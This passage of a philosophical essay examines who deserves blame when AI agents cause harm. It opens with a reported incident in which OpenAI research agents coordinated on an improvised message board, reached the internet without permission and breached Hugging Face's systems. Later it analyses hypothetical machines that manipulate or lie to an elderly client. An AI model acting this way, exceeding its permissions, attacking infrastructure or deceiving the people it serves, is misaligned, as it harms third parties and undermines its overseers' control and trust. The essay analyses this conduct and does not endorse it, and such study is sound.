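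It is also unclear whether the agents cared about anyone. Like psychopaths, they recognised that something was wrong and did it anyway. But some of them gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and psychopaths don't usually sacrifice themselves for others. If the agents showed any concern, it was mostly for other agents and hardly ever for the people whose data they took.

### A run, a crowd, a model or a company

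Each agent was a single run of a model, working on one task with its own history and notes. A run is the most natural thing to blame for what it knew and did, since one run refused to join while hundreds of others attacked. But runs don't last, and a system reset could erase a run's recent memories while leaving its messages on the board. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, apparently because something outside them shut them down.

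That doesn't necessarily clear them of blame, just as falling into a coma doesn't clear a murderer. A run that hands over its work is a harder case. The run that started the message board passed its notes to a newer run with the same task, and the newer run then directed hundreds of others. If these were two agents, the second deserves no blame for what the first did before they had any contact, even though it used the same model and continued the same project.

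OpenAI describes the agents together as an "automated agent collective". They had shared aims, gave each other assignments and respected some vetoes, so they had part of what List looks for in a group agent. But they had no settled way of making decisions. A single agent could block an email, and another could approve its own plan by waiting 40 seconds. The group never decided to attack Hugging Face. One agent found a method that worked, another posted a copy of it, and hundreds switched to using it. They acted more like a crowd that starts looting after someone breaks a window than like the ferry company's managers taking a vote. The members of a crowd can all deserve blame even if the crowd itself is not an agent that deserves blame too.

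OpenAI directed its response at the model, shutting down the whole family of research models and locking away the files needed to run them. A company would do this with any dangerous product, so it doesn't imply that the model deserved anything. The tendency to break rules does seem to belong to the model, because so many of its runs behaved alike. Using Watson's distinction, someone could say that the attack was attributable to the model but that the model wasn't accountable for it. But the tendency also depended heavily on circumstances. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products could make agents over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. And if the model is the agent, then it both joined the attack and refused to, which makes more sense as a description of two agents with the same character.

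A case against the company is much easier to make. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI closed the security holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared.

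According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't appreciate the importance of the message board at the time. This is like the insurance company whose clerks each knew part of what mattered and never spoke to each other. OpenAI could have been negligent even if nobody there foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

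Hugging Face was more forgiving. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, but when OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ACS's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack* reports that OpenAI took responsibility and that the two companies investigated the attack together. OpenAI also called its models' actions "unintended", which tells us that OpenAI didn't intend them but not what the agents intended. AISI took a similar approach to its own incident. It described signs of deceptive behaviour by the agents, but listed its own decision to disable some of their safeguards among the possible causes.

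Commentators disagreed about how much to emphasise the machines' role. The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Korea Times that talk of an AI acting on its own draws some criticism away from OpenAI, because "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Shea-Blymyer stressed that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent "did this hack all by itself". Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) likewise notes that no human told the models how to solve their problem.

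Both descriptions can be true. If a manager ignores warnings about a dishonest clerk and leaves the safe open, and the clerk empties it, both deserve blame for the theft. Blaming the clerk doesn't reduce the blame the manager deserves. Cools is right that people may forget this when the clerk is a machine. Even if the agents can't deserve blame at all, OpenAI's negligence would still be a reason to blame the company, so this attack wouldn't leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

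## Autonomous weapons: who is to blame if the machine cannot be

A more careful organisation than OpenAI might take every reasonable precaution, and its machine could still do something terrible. If the theory-of-mind requirement also exempts the machine, nobody seems to deserve blame. Philosophers have mainly discussed this possibility for weapons, but some of the best-known early examples are a lift, a toy dog and a vehicle on Mars.

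### The vehicle on Mars

People usually hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does if it works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains this in terms of control. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the man couldn't control that. Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

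Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and avoids ground that looks difficult. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias tells similar stories about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, then runs into a child. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like these, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to be responsible for it. He doesn't think better engineering will remove the gap, because a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors to learn.

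Matthias concludes too quickly that nobody is responsible for an action that nobody could have predicted. The makers of the robot dog may not have foreseen the gallop, but they could have foreseen that a machine that could change how it walks might hurt a child, and they could have limited its speed. Matthias partly allows for this, since he says that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. There is a responsibility gap only when people took a reasonable risk or had no reason to suspect one.

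Nobody would seriously blame the lift, so these examples don't depend on any theory of moral agency. The requirement starts to matter when a machine is sophisticated enough that someone might want to put it on trial.

### The surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes an aircraft, controlled by an AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. The system hasn't mistaken them for anyone else, and it has reasons for the attack. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps the bombing will frighten other soldiers who are watching. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

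1. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we could justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We could not justly hold the designers or programmers of an autonomous weapon responsible for what it decides to do.
3. We could not justly hold the commander who sent it responsible either.
4. We could not justly hold the weapon itself responsible.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
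6. So it is wrong to wage war with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for the decision to kill them, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who killed them and why, and courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that any war will involve some deaths for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that make this normal.

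Sparrow's case for the next two premises depends on the weapon's independence. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) explains his view that designers who build a machine that learns for itself can no longer predict or control what it does. A commander is responsible for the results when her subordinates obey her orders, but not when they disobey. Sparrow compares blaming people for an autonomous weapon's decisions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home (quoted in Kneer and Christen, 2023, *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*).

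Sparrow defends the fourth premise by arguing that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. If engineers built one that could suffer, he thinks, it would probably be a full moral agent whose life had value, so armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to war instead of a human. The theory-of-mind requirement would support the same premise without any claim about suffering, because if the aircraft lacked a normal adult's theory of mind, it wouldn't be a moral agent and we couldn't justly hold it responsible.

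But the aircraft in the story seems to understand other minds fairly well. To recognise a surrender, it has to grasp that the soldiers want to stop fighting and want their enemy to know this. If it bombs them to frighten the onlookers, it must also expect the onlookers to be afraid. So it meets the weak reading of the requirement, at least by the performance standard, and may well meet the middle one. Only the strong reading could clearly exempt it, and that would mean excusing it for a massacre because it was bad at something like detecting sarcasm.

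A cruder weapon might have learned to attach a lower value to targets with raised arms and white cloths, without any idea that people want things. Every reading of the theory-of-mind requirement would exempt this weapon from blame. But the weapon didn't know that the men it chose to kill were surrendering, so it is much harder to see why its choice should relieve the commander of responsibility. The requirement therefore best supports Sparrow's premise that the machine can't be blamed in the cases where his premises that no person can be blamed are least plausible.

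### Deciding without being responsible

Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if an autonomous weapon really makes decisions, it is responsible for them and would also have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern. If it doesn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it does whenever many people cause a harm together. Robillard believes that no computer program will ever be conscious, and that a machine's apparent decisions are really the collective intention of its programmers. He also worries that talk of a gap will encourage those programmers to think they are not responsible.

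A four-year-old who bites his brother is a problem for this argument, because he makes a decision but isn't responsible for it as an adult would be. A machine might likewise choose its targets for reasons of its own but understand too little to deserve blame. If such a machine "really makes decisions", then some real decision-makers aren't responsible for what they decide. If only moral agents really make decisions, then real decision-makers are responsible, but people aren't necessarily to blame for everything done by machines that aren't moral agents. A dog isn't a moral agent either, but it may bite a postman after ten years of being gentle, and an owner who had no reason to expect the bite did nothing wrong.

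Robillard could reply that the bite was an accident. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some bad and unforeseeable events, and says only that such events aren't unique to autonomous weapons. Sparrow also accepts that such accidents happen, so the two disagree mainly about how common they would be with autonomous weapons.

### Giving a weapon to a child

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who also act for reasons without being fully responsible. Simpson and Müller agree that nobody may be fully responsible for a harm done by children. Their example is the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in 1993, assuming that the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen it. But they hold that adults are responsible for the killings child soldiers carry out. In the case of the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, those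 adults are its leader, Joseph Kony, and the people who helped him. They add that even in a just war it would be negligent to give a child a weapon, because using it properly takes technical and moral competence, just as it would be negligent to give a learner the keys to a car and let him drive off alone.

This reply uses the theory-of-mind requirement to challenge Sparrow's third premise. If a weapon isn't a moral agent because it can't understand what surrendering soldiers want, that inability is a strong reason not to let it decide whether to bomb them. A commander who knew about the defect can't use it as an excuse for letting the weapon decide.

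The reply is weaker if misuse is very unlikely. Suppose years of honest testing show that an autonomous aircraft attacks surrendering soldiers much less often than human pilots do. A commander deploys it carefully, and it bombs a column of prisoners. She wasn't negligent, and she may have chosen the aircraft to protect people like those prisoners.

Simpson and Müller compare harms like this to those involving bridges and drugs. A bridge's tolerance level is the degree of reliability it has to meet. If a bridge meets a sensible tolerance level but a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, nobody is to blame. Similarly, one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a malaria drug is safe enough, because that depends on how many other patients have them. The company that sells the drug is responsible for such harms because it knows they can happen, but it isn't necessarily blameworthy. Simpson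 and Müller conclude that autonomous weapons can create a blameworthiness gap but not a responsibility gap.

They therefore think it matters more whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly than whether someone is responsible for every death, and they argue that some autonomous weapons would distribute those risks fairly. They also think governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make these weapons.

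Even if the bombing of the prisoners, unlike the flood, was deliberate, that doesn't make a careful commander guilty. If the aircraft is a moral agent, people can blame the aircraft. If it isn't, its "decision" is a failure of a very complicated product, and the comparison with the drug is fair.

Other philosophers try to guarantee that someone will answer for each death. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This person would have to volunteer, and would gain social prestige in return. The arrangement would give grieving families someone to question, which is part of what Sparrow wants. But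 signing a form can't make a general deserve blame for a massacre, though it could at most make her owe compensation.

### Who supplied the rules

Hew reaches a conclusion close to Robillard's without relying on any claim about consciousness. According to *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), we should ask who or what supplied a machine's rules, then who or what supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain ends with a human outside the system, as in the simplest case, a mousetrap, the machine bears no responsibility and humans bear all of it. The same is true of a machine that learns, because its original design governs how it changes itself, a point Courtenage also makes. To be responsible, a machine would have to rewrite the part of itself that supplies its rules until nothing its makers contributed remained. Hew thinks adult humans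 can be responsible because they are among the suppliers of their own rules.

The test does not depend on theory of mind. It would exempt today's language models if their abilities come from training that people set up, however well those models do on false-belief tasks such as the one about Maxi and his chocolate.

Hew argues that human responsibility does not fade as machines build other machines. Suppose a person starts a machine that builds a second machine, which builds a third, and after a thousand steps the last one produces a mousetrap. She could have made the same mousetrap by hand, so the length of the process can't make her less responsible for it.

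This shows that passing work through machines doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, but it doesn't show that there is always some human responsibility to preserve. Nobody was to blame for losing the remote-controlled vehicle on Mars, although the vehicle had no responsibility of its own. Hew answers Matthias that individuals choose to build or use an unpredictable machine and are responsible for that choice. They are responsible for it, but a reasonable choice can turn out badly. Hew's conclusion goes too far if "full responsibility" includes blame. If the phrase means that people must answer for what their machines do, the conclusion is compatible with Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap.

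### Permission to kill

Even a weapon that never made a mistake might wrong the soldiers it killed. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins raise an objection that would apply even to such a weapon, because it is about who may kill in war. Two of them had argued earlier that Sparrow's objection would lose its force against a flawless weapon, since there would be no crimes to answer for.

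Skerker and his co-authors start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to attack each other. They argue that soldiers who volunteer give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. A machine can't understand this, they say, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. They add that a soldier can't transfer his permission to kill to something that can't take on the duties attached to it. They conclude that anyone who sends an autonomous weapon to choose and kill soldiers breaks the agreement between combatants and disrespects the people it kills. They don't claim that this objection always outweighs the lives such a weapon might save. They offer it mainly to explain why many people find killing by machines grotesque.

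Their condition differs from the theory-of-mind requirement. A weapon could predict exactly when soldiers will panic, run or surrender without understanding why their lives matter. And a human soldier who reads faces as badly as Ruth, the autistic accountant, still knows that the people on the other side want to live. At most, their argument supports the weak reading together with something like concern or experience.

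It may also exclude too many humans. If Baxter is right that psychopaths can't see other people as valuable, an army that sends a psychopath into battle breaks the agreement too, even if he follows every rule. Few people would think that the enemy soldiers he shot in a fair fight were wronged in a special way, though the idea is not absurd.

Another difficulty is that a commander who fires a missile uses it to kill, without transferring her permission to it. Perhaps the same is true when she uses an autonomous weapon. Skerker and colleagues could answer that she never considered the particular people the weapon picked out. But a gunner who shells a position behind a hill may not have considered the people there individually either. Skerker and colleagues would have to explain why the weapon's selection of targets changes what the commander is doing, even though the weapon isn't an agent that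 could hold a permission.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow writes that we typically "baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. Experiments suggest that many people don't.

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 people in the United States about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis knows there is a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In the simplest version, Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but no concept of human health and no theory of mind. In another, it has the concepts of pollution and human health, can talk with people, and forms and tests hypotheses about what they think. A third version adds something like emotions; for example, Jarvis learns what distress is by associating it with a low battery. Half the participants read that the pollution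 made people seriously ill, and the other half read that nobody suffered.

On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the simplest Jarvis much less than the other two and thought it less reckless. Adding the quasi-emotions made no reliable difference. Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine when it has a theory of mind. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether ordinary people accept something like the requirement, but it has a serious flaw, because the robots with a theory of mind also had the concepts of pollution and human health, which the simplest Jarvis lacked. Participants may have blamed it less because they thought it couldn't know about a risk to people's health, rather than because it lacked a theory of mind.

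Participants also thought the company had acted less recklessly and less wrongly when it used one of the smarter robots. They seemed to blame the company less too, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The difference is therefore at best suggestive evidence that people shift blame from a machine's user to the machine as the machine becomes more sophisticated.

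*Guilty Artificial Minds* used a similar story with 513 participants, but Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. The most important factor was whether Jarvis knew that the fertiliser polluted the water. Participants attributed this knowledge to the robot about as readily as to the human or the company, even when they could choose a weaker description, such as that it "had information". But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. One explanation is that after a real disaster people want a human to answer for it, so they are less willing to blame a robot.

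That explanation is plausible, but the finding is fragile. The difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). The experiment with the three versions of Jarvis found no reliable effect of the outcome on how much people blamed the robot.

Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's case on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. People thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods, by nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation, but on average they still rated its moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale. Among participants in Japan, the average rating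 wasn't reliably different from the midpoint.

They also held General Smith more responsible when he had sent EMEX2, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This is the opposite of Kneer and Christen's conclusion that people partly excuse a commander who works with a machine. The average of the ratings for pilot and general was about the same whichever pilot flew. People seem to have divided a similar amount of responsibility differently, rather than leaving some of it with nobody.

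This is consistent with the result about the farming company. A company may look less guilty with a clever robot than with a simple one, while a general looks guiltier with a clever robot than with a human pilot. Both results make sense if people see a clever robot as something between a tool and a subordinate.

These results suggest how people could misplace blame. Kneer and Christen discuss the philosopher John Danaher's worry that people want to punish somebody when a machine does harm, even if nobody deserves it. They might then blame an innocent officer. They might also blame the machine and excuse a careless officer. A manufacturer could encourage this by advertising how well its machine understands people.

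### What the law asks

Courts can usually avoid deciding whether a machine is a moral agent. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

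The farming company therefore couldn't escape liability in California by pointing out that Jarvis chose the fertiliser, but it could try to show that it couldn't have known about the danger. The statute doesn't make companies pay for everything their machines do, so it doesn't close Matthias's gap completely. Strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, could close more of it. Robillard suggests that the rules for companies that distribute medicines could be a starting point.

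Criminal law is different, because convicting someone of a war crime implies that he deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen note that Western criminal law discourages punishing people for unlucky accidents. Strict liability could compensate the families of the surrendering soldiers, but it wouldn't justify imprisoning a careful commander.

The statute is also compatible with any view about moral agency. If Jarvis understood the villagers' interests and could fairly be blamed for poisoning their water, the company might still have to compensate them, as it might if a human employee had done it.

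## Three possible future machines

Kneer and Stuart invented Jarvis, the potato-farming robot, to study whom people blame, but imaginary machines can also help us work out whom people should blame. In human adults, understanding others, responding to moral reasons and having conscious experiences usually go together, so it is hard to tell which of them an agent must have to deserve blame. Future machines might have some of them without the others.

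### Iago, Keeper and Zombie

Suppose Edith, who is 82 and lives alone, lets a machine manage her savings. The machine could be any of the following three.

Iago, a machine named after the villain in *Othello*, understands people better than any adult does. After a few phone calls, it has worked out that Edith is lonely, trusts anyone who remembers her late husband, and would be too ashamed to tell her daughter if she lost money. Its owner has told it to attract money to an investment fund and believes it does so honestly. Iago chats with Edith about her husband until she moves her savings into the fund, which it knows will fail. It could explain why this is wrong as well as a philosophy lecturer could, but it never treats the explanation as a reason to stop. Iago is conscious and enjoys its success.

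Keeper follows rules, such as never moving money without a signature and never charging a fee it hasn't disclosed. It has broken a rule once in millions of transactions, when it charged Edith an undisclosed fee. It isn't conscious, and it has no model of what anyone believes, wants or feels. When a conman tells Edith that a transfer form is a petition and she signs it, Keeper checks the signature and sends the money.

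Zombie understands people about as well as a typical adult does and gives weight to their interests. It once refused to sell Edith an insurance policy because she had misunderstood what it covered. Later, it carelessly loses some of her money and tells her that the market fell, because it doesn't want to lose her as a client. It could have told her the truth, as it had told other clients in the same position. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. This machine needn't be an exact copy of a human, but it also has no experiences, so it feels nothing when it apologises to Edith.

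Let's assume that being designed isn't a kind of manipulation that removes blame, since otherwise all three machines are exempt. By the performance standard, Iago meets the theory-of-mind requirement on every reading, and Keeper fails it on every reading. Zombie also meets it on every reading, provided that a machine can grasp what feelings are without having any.

### Agency without mental states

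In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a test that even Keeper could pass. They count something as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Keeper is interactive because it responds to the forms people send. It is autonomous in their sense if it can change its own state without an outside prompt, for example by starting a monthly check of its accounts. It is adaptable if it can change the rules that govern how it responds, perhaps after an auditor corrects it. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to consider. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. The test does not require beliefs, wants or feelings, and all three machines pass.

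Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls views of this kind highly revisionary and thinks their defenders need to justify their wide definitions. Floridi and Sanders have a partial answer, because they separate accountability from responsibility. People can identify a machine as the source of some harm, and correct it or switch it off, without implying that it deserves blame. That seems a sensible way to deal with Keeper, but it means Keeper can be a moral agent in their sense without being one in the sense the theory-of-mind requirement is about.

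Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, also defends an account of moral agency without internal states, but he thinks a machine could be morally responsible for something that no human was responsible for, even if nobody could punish it. He argues that requiring internal states runs into the problem of other minds: nobody can directly observe anyone else's experiences. This is a good reason to accept uncertainty about a machine's mind, but not a good reason to ignore its mind altogether. Jurors can't observe a defendant's intentions either, so they infer them from the evidence. If Keeper's engineers could show that nothing inside it represents what Edith wants, a jury would have better evidence about Keeper than juries usually have about people.

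### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set a more demanding test in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. An agent has the control that responsibility requires if the process that produces its action is its own and responds to reasons. Responding to reasons means recognising them and acting on them, and the test is stricter about recognition. The agent must recognise an understandable pattern of reasons, including some moral ones, but there need only be some good reason to act differently that would have moved it. None of this has to involve deliberation. *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* (Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller, 2021) gives the example of someone who jumps into the water to save a drowning child without giving it a thought.

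Alfred Mele objected that being able to act on one reason is not enough for moral responsibility. Suppose a man is so afraid of going outside that he would leave home only if the house were on fire. He could act on that one reason, but it would be harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza hold that someone who can act on one reason has a general power to act on others, which is hard to believe about this man.

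Their view might therefore be too generous to Iago, which would leave Edith alone if the fine were large enough. But Iago also has trouble with the first part of the test. Semler distinguishes noticing a morally relevant fact from treating it as a reason. In her example, Aleks can get home sooner by taking a path on which he would injure a bystander. He might notice this without counting it against taking the path. Iago notices all such facts but treats none of them as a reason. It knows what other people treat as moral reasons, much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids. *Beyond Personhood* likewise points out that a system can represent complex moral judgments without being able to act on them.

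Keeper hardly ever does what moral reasons forbid, but it doesn't recognise the wider pattern of reasons that the test requires. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that a machine doesn't need a special detector for moral facts. People can tell that a swimmer needs help because she is shouting and waving her arms, and a machine could use the same signs. Keeper uses a signature as a sign that Edith agrees to a transfer. When the conman tricks her, Keeper sends the money because it has her signature, even though she hasn't agreed. Responding to her signature resembles responding to her agreement only as long as the two occur together. Keeper might still pass the test for a few simple transactions.

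Zombie passes easily. It noticed that Edith had misunderstood the policy, took this as a reason not to sell it, and didn't sell it. It could also have told her about the loss.

### Can something that feels nothing deserve blame?

Many philosophers would still exempt Zombie because it isn't conscious. Himma starts from two capacities that are widely thought to be enough for moral agency. One is free choice, which a man lacks if someone injects him with a drug that makes him helplessly angry. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which involves understanding concepts such as "wrong", grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. Consciousness isn't part of the definition of either capacity, but Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both require it. He adds that it seems irrational to praise or censure anything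 that can't feel emotions such as pride or shame.

This test exempts Keeper and Zombie but probably not Iago, who is conscious, knows which acts are wrong and can at least feel proud. This is uncomfortable because Zombie is the only one of the three that ever does anything for Edith's sake. The claim that blame requires the ability to feel shame is also doubtful, because it would exempt a swindler who has never felt any. Himma could reply that even a shameless swindler dislikes disgrace, so censure can still affect him. But that would only explain why censuring him is useful. A murderer who falls into a coma still deserves blame, even though censure can't affect him.

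Semler's argument for the opposite view depends on separating two kinds of consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning, memory and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. She thinks moral agents obviously need access consciousness, and Zombie has it. She then considers four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that none of them needs phenomenal consciousness.

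The first is action. Acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions, but these often don't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but the belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker for writing on a whiteboard and feel no longing.

Moral concepts are harder, because many of them seem to be about feelings. Semler answers that people have a third-person concept of pain, which they use to think about other people's pain. Zombie can know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno objects that a being without moral emotions can't fully grasp what "wrong" means. He compares it to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. He says she can't understand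 why certain colours make people calm or happy, because this depends on how the colours look. Semler replies that she can still learn, for instance, that blue makes people feel calm. Missing some of these connections doesn't mean she has no concept of red, Semler argues, because nobody grasps every aspect of any concept.

Her third capacity is responding to moral reasons, and the fourth is moral understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's description of understanding, in which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Zombie can explain why it should not have lied to Edith, and can see that hiding a surgical mistake from a patient is wrong for the same reason. Some philosophers think that understanding also requires affective empathy, or sharing another person's feelings.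 Semler thinks that cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone feels, could be enough. A man may understand disloyalty better after a friend betrays him, but he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal.

Carissa Véliz has a good answer to examples like this one. The man had never been betrayed, but he had felt other kinds of pain, and Véliz thinks people can understand feelings they haven't had because they have some experience of pleasure and pain. Zombie has no experience to draw on. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents have to explain what a little experience adds.

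They could explain it with a thermostat. In a loose sense, a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, but nobody wrongs it by opening a window. To know why hurting Edith is different, Zombie has to know that she feels something and the thermostat doesn't. It could learn this from people and use it to infer, for example, that a paralysed patient who can't complain may still be in pain. Véliz could say that "pain" would still only be Zombie's label for whatever people tell it to prevent. If she is right, Zombie is like the guest who knows that his hosts forbid stepping on the threshold but doesn't know that they mind. It would then fail even the weak reading of the theory-of-mind requirement, however well it predicted people's behaviour.

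This objection is more convincing for some wrongs than for others. A machine that had never felt anything might well fail to understand what is so bad about torture. But Zombie lied to Edith about her own money, which left her unable to decide for herself what to do with it. Zombie could understand why that was wrong if it knew what she was trying to do and how the lie interfered. It does not seem to need to know any more about her distress to be at fault.

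Véliz also argues that people act morally because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause and care about it, so a being without feelings would lack this motive. Semler replies that Zombie can want others to be well off without feeling anything. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since getting what it wants for itself never feels good. Semler's reply seems right if desires are simply states that lead to action, but anyone who thinks that caring about Edith means having feelings about her will disagree.

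### Knowing which one you are

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a machine could meet nearly all of the knowledge condition on blame. For instance, it could learn to classify actions as right or wrong in different circumstances and improve with feedback. But they aren't sure whether it could be aware of an action as its own.

They illustrate this with a story about Marta. During the pandemic, doctors develop a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta takes it, but because of a trick of the light she doesn't see that her nose has changed colour, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she can believe the neighbour and still not be to blame for going. To be to blame, she needs a first-person belief, the kind she would express with "I".

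More impersonal information wouldn't help a machine recognize itself. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine that the *Star Wars* robots C3PO and R2D2 know every impersonal fact about the place they are in, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO could know all this without knowing that it is C3PO. Name tags wouldn't solve the problem, because each robot would still have to know which tag was its own.

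This gap affects the middle reading too. Suppose Zombie works for Edith's bank as System 14. It might understand perfectly that Edith thinks System 14 lied to her, and that she is furious, without realising that she is furious with it. It would then understand her resentment as someone understands a quarrel between strangers. So modelling other people's minds, even very well, isn't enough to understand blame.

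Philosophers disagree about what first-person awareness requires. Some explain it by conscious experience, in which case Iago could have it but Keeper and Zombie probably could not. Sebastián has argued elsewhere that it comes from the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. Others deny that first-person thought is a special kind of thought. A practical test would be to tell Zombie that System 14 has been overcharging Edith. If Zombie lowers its own charges straight away, instead of reporting System 14 to the bank, it seems to know that it is System 14. Even Keeper might pass that test, though someone who thinks first-person awareness requires consciousness would say the test measures only behavior.

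An objection based on Michael McKenna's work is that machines can label actions as wrong without understanding what makes them wrong, so their actions can't carry moral meaning. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that McKenna models moral meaning on the meaning of speech, and that the language model GPT-3 could already hold an intelligible conversation. This reply is weak because Iago could talk about honesty more intelligently than most people, and its treatment of Edith would still express nothing but its interest in her money.

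### What people do when they blame

All these tests concern what an agent has to be like to deserve blame. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) starts instead from how people actually hold each other responsible, and its conclusion favours Keeper. Gogoshin argues that people can see only each other's behaviour, not the reasons behind it. They seldom ask why someone did the right thing, so they approve of a man who helps a stranger only to impress his friends. Blame also works partly by conditioning. If a man breaks his promise to help a friend move house to watch the end of a match, his friend's resentment stings. That gives him a reason to keep his promises, but it isn't why breaking them is wrong.

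Gogoshin concludes that these practices require only the capacity to behave reliably according to moral norms, so a robot with that capacity is responsible and belongs to the moral community. She distinguishes this capacity from moral autonomy, which is acting for the moral reason itself. She doesn't expect robots to have moral autonomy, and she suspects that many people don't either. If she is right about people, communities that demanded more than reliable behaviour would exclude many of their present members.

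Critics point out that a robot can't feel guilt, so blaming it would leave victims unsatisfied and might turn the robot into a scapegoat. Gogoshin answers that people often can't get satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, for example from someone struggling with addiction. She proposes institutions that would help make amends on behalf of people who can't, and thinks they could do the same for robots. She also notes that an agent can be responsible even if openly blaming it is never appropriate.

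A more basic difficulty remains, because people judge motives by behaviour but don't judge behaviour alone. If they did, the woman in Strawson's example would resent an accident as much as an act of contempt. Gogoshin accepts that people look into motives more closely when someone has done wrong, which is when they need to decide about blame. She also holds that adults who constantly break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. This has the strange implication that Iago might deserve blame for one swindle in an honest career but not for swindling every client it had.

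### Blame with a different purpose

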